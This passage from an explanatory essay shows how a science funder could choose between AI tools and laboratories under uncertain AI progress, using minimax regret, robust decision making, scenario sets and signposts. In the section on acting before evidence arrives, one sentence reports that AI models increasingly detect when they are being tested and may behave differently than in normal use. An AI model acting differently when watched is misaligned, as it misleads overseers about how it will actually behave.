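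Some people disagree too much for this to work. Suppose the three experts' 2%, 10% and 60% were their probabilities for the third scenario. The first two would prefer laboratories and the third would prefer AI tools. The split is nobody's first choice, but it is the easiest option for all three to accept. By their own estimates, they would lose only 0.9, 0.5 and at most 0.6 units by accepting it. The first expert would lose about 3.8 units or more if everything were spent on AI tools, and the third would lose at least 2.2 if everything were spent on laboratories.

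### Minimax regret

A funder can also compare the options without any probabilities. The *regret* of an option is how much less it produces than the best option for the scenario that occurs. If AI stalls, laboratories produce 5 units and AI tools produce 1, so the regret of having chosen AI tools is 4. The full table is:

| | AI stalls | AI helps, but experiments limit progress | AI replaces much experimental work | Largest regret |
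|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Laboratories and trials | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Split | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is again the split. A funder who prepared only for the worst would instead compare each option's lowest payoff and choose laboratories, which never produce less than 5.

One weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. It favours the split even if everyone agrees that the third scenario has a 1% chance, although laboratories would then have the higher expected value.

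Adding a poor option can also change the choice between two better ones under minimax regret. Suppose someone proposes training thousands of human data analysts, which would be worth 12 if AI stalls and nothing otherwise. The split now falls 8 short of the best option if AI stalls, while the largest regret for laboratories is still 7. Under the rule, the funder should therefore switch from the split to laboratories because of a programme it doesn't want. A sensible way to use minimax regret is to find a promising option, then check at which probabilities that option has a higher expected value than the others.

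### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than three scenarios. *Robust decision making* is a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed for such cases. A *robust* option is one that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
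2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how a plan would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. Everyone considers changes that would prevent those failures, and whether the changes are worth their cost. They then repeat the process with the revised plan.

RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

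The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a fixed threshold, and acting if it had. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early, which failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that even residents who doubted climate change supported it.

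These results show how much a plan can gain from a rule for changing it. But they come from a model, and from the institute that invented the method, so we can't conclude from them that the region will get cheaper water.

The method can also expose an unnoticed assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing federal insurance against terrorist attacks. Two government agencies calculated that it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and found that the insurance would save money at almost any other level of compensation. In forecasts about science, the assumption that the slow share of research will stay the same could also determine the answer.

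Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis backward, because it starts from a plan and looks for the assumptions under which another plan would be better. In the example of the invented funder, anyone who wants to spend everything on AI tools must believe that AI has at least an even chance of replacing much experimental work. That belief is much easier to debate than a full forecast for 2036.

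It is less clear what "reasonably well" should mean. One version of the method, *robust satisficing*, is to set a goal and choose the option that meets it in the most futures. The choice can then depend on the goal. If the funder's goal is 5 units, laboratories meet it in all three scenarios and the split meets it in two. If the goal is 6, the split still meets it in two, but laboratories meet it in only one. The funder can at least fix the goal before seeing the results, so that it isn't chosen to favor one option. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the reasons for satisficing of this kind and uses them to choose among competing versions of the rule.

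### Is a robust choice too timid?

Great discoveries often come from people who bet heavily on one idea, so a funder who always hedges might miss them. In the example, the split gives up 3 of the 12 units that AI tools would produce in the third scenario.

But robust methods don't always favour the middle option, because a large enough possible gain makes the cautious choice the one with the most regret. Suppose AI tools were worth 20 in the third scenario and the split were worth 13. The largest regrets would then be 5 for AI tools, 15 for laboratories and 7 for the split, so minimax regret would favour spending everything on AI tools.

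A funder also doesn't need to hedge within its own budget. If other foundations already pay for laboratories, one that spends everything on AI tools may make the field's spending more balanced. The objection is strongest when every funder copies the same cautious mixture, because then nobody makes large bets.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

People who can't agree on probabilities may not agree on the list of scenarios either. In February 2026 the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues set out in full the four scenarios that the *International AI Safety Report* summarised. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, using evidence up to October 2025. They could not rule out any of the four scenarios, which range from a stall to AI that broadly surpasses people, and they chose not to give probabilities.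 The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict how fast AI would progress.

In June the British Government Office for Science published a different set of five scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which also leaves out how likely they are. In the slowest ones, AI progress slows but does not stop, so a planner who used only this set would never test a plan against the OECD's stall. The office had built its original set in 2023 by combining the extremes of five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made little sense, and experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative. That is a good way to find scenarios that will test a plan, but the final list doesn't show which ones the experts thought most likely.

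Neither set replaces a forecast about science. Even in the OECD's fastest scenario, robots are worse than people at most physical work unless they were developed for that particular job. That scenario could lead to the invented funder's second case or its third, depending on whether laboratories get robots that can do their experiments.

If someone disputes the list of scenarios, the funder's best response is to add the missing one and see whether the choice changes. Kapoor and Narayanan might object that the funder has ignored the possibility that AI slows science down by flooding it with unreliable results. If AI tools are worth −2 in that scenario, laboratories 6 and the split 3, the largest regret becomes 8 for AI tools and 7 for laboratories, and stays at 3 for the split. The choice doesn't change, so the funder can leave that argument unsettled. The scenario in which AI tools are worth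 20 does change the choice, so the funder should spend its time working out whether that one is realistic.

### When half a laboratory is useless

Splitting the money can fail badly when a project needs a minimum investment. A clinical trial with half the patients it needs may not show whether a drug works, and a half-built laboratory produces no research.

If the funder's laboratories need more than half the money to be any use, the split might be worth only 1, 3 and 7 in the three scenarios. AI tools alone would be worth 1, 4 and 12. The split would be worth the same in the first scenario and less in the other two, so no probabilities could make it the better choice.

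The funder should therefore find out the minimum useful size of each project before dividing the money. If half the money is too little for a project, the funder can share the cost of a laboratory with another funder, or pay for one project in full now and the other later. It can also choose a smaller project of the same kind, such as expanding an existing trial network instead of starting a new one. If none of these is possible, the funder has to choose between the projects and rely more on the forecasts.

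### Signposts

The water agency's five-yearly check is a *signpost*, a measurement that people agree in advance will trigger a change of plan. The Thames Estuary flood defence plan, which protects 1.25 million people, works similarly. According to Kalra and colleagues, its managers monitor indicators such as sea level and review the plan every five to ten years. If the sea rises faster than expected, they can bring forward the decision on larger defences.

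Unlike a crux, a signpost doesn't need to make forecasts converge. The sceptic and the optimist can keep their views about AI as long as they agree on what the funder will do after each result. They will find it easier to agree beforehand, when neither knows whom the result will favour.

These signposts could help a funder of biology. The triggers are only illustrations:

| Measurement | Trigger | Change of plan |
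|---|---|---|
| Share of hypotheses that other laboratories confirm or reject within three years | Doubles, because experiments have become faster | Move money towards AI tools |
| Share of project time spent waiting for experiments | Rises above 80% | Move money towards laboratories and trials |
| Accuracy of simulations in predicting experiments whose results the developers haven't seen | Matches that of a repeated experiment | Stop building the laboratories that the simulations can replace |
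| Share of AI-assisted findings that other laboratories can reproduce | Falls 10 points below that of other findings | Pay for more checking before funding more research |

The first of these measures the time from a hypothesis to a validated result, which is close to what Amodei's forecast is about. It is better to register a set of hypotheses when the funder approves the projects, and count how many have a confirmed answer after three years, than to average the time completed projects took. An average would leave out the slow projects that haven't finished. Early registration also stops researchers from improving their figures by waiting to register a hypothesis until they have nearly tested it.

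The trigger should lie outside normal variation. The number of drugs approved each year varies so much that a funder who used it as a signpost could easily act on a false alarm. Someone without a stake in the result should do the measuring, because researchers will know which answer brings them more money.

A signpost is valuable because most funders spend gradually. Suppose the invented funder spends half its budget in the first five years and half in the next five, and considers the three scenarios equally likely. If it splits the money throughout, it can expect 7 units. If a signpost shows after five years which scenario is occurring, the funder can spend the second half on the best option. A full budget spent that way would produce 5, 9 or 12 units depending on the scenario, or 8.7 on average, so the expected total rises to (7 + 8.7)/2, or about 7.8. A less reliable signpost would add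 less, and a misleading one could do harm.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, make a similar case in *From AGI to ASI* for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what is slowing it down. They think this modest effort could greatly improve forecasts. They also warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty becomes so wide that a mean or median forecast may not help anyone decide.

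### Acting before the evidence arrives

Waiting for better evidence can be risky, and so can acting without it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work or even do harm, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They write about the risks of AI, but science funders and drug regulators face the same choice. A government that expects a compressed century might build trial centres that simulations soon make unnecessary. If it waits for proof instead, patients might wait years for treatments that already exist in laboratories.

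Bengio and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios. They also describe "if-then" commitments, in which an AI company promises specific safeguards if its models reach a given level of ability. These work like signposts and depend just as much on good measurement. AI models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so a test may not show what they would do in normal use.

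In the invented example, a funder that could learn for certain which scenario was coming before spending anything would raise its expected result from 7 units to 8.7. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than about 19% of the value. If research loses 5% of its value for each year of delay, a three-year wait would be worthwhile but a five-year wait would not. Real evidence is never this conclusive, so the longest worthwhile wait would be shorter in practice.

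The harm from waiting also depends on how long a project takes to build. If a trial network takes five years to set up and a signpost appears only two years before the network is needed, a funder who waits for the signpost will have the network three years late. A laboratory, by contrast, can subscribe to AI tools within days and cancel if they don't work well. It makes sense to start early on things that take a long time to build, and to avoid long contracts for things that are easy to buy and soon out of date.

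Laboratories and trial centres are harder to undo, which is a reason to look for a cheap first step. Economists call such a step a *real option* because it gives the right, but not the obligation, to go further. Kalra and colleagues describe a study of Campeche, Mexico, that compared building a high sea wall with restoring a mangrove forest. The wall would not be worth its cost for several decades, while the mangroves would provide some protection and let the city postpone the decision about the wall. A science funder could train trial staff, sign agreements with hospitals and design a patient registry now, then pay for the full network only if promising drug candidates begin to accumulate.
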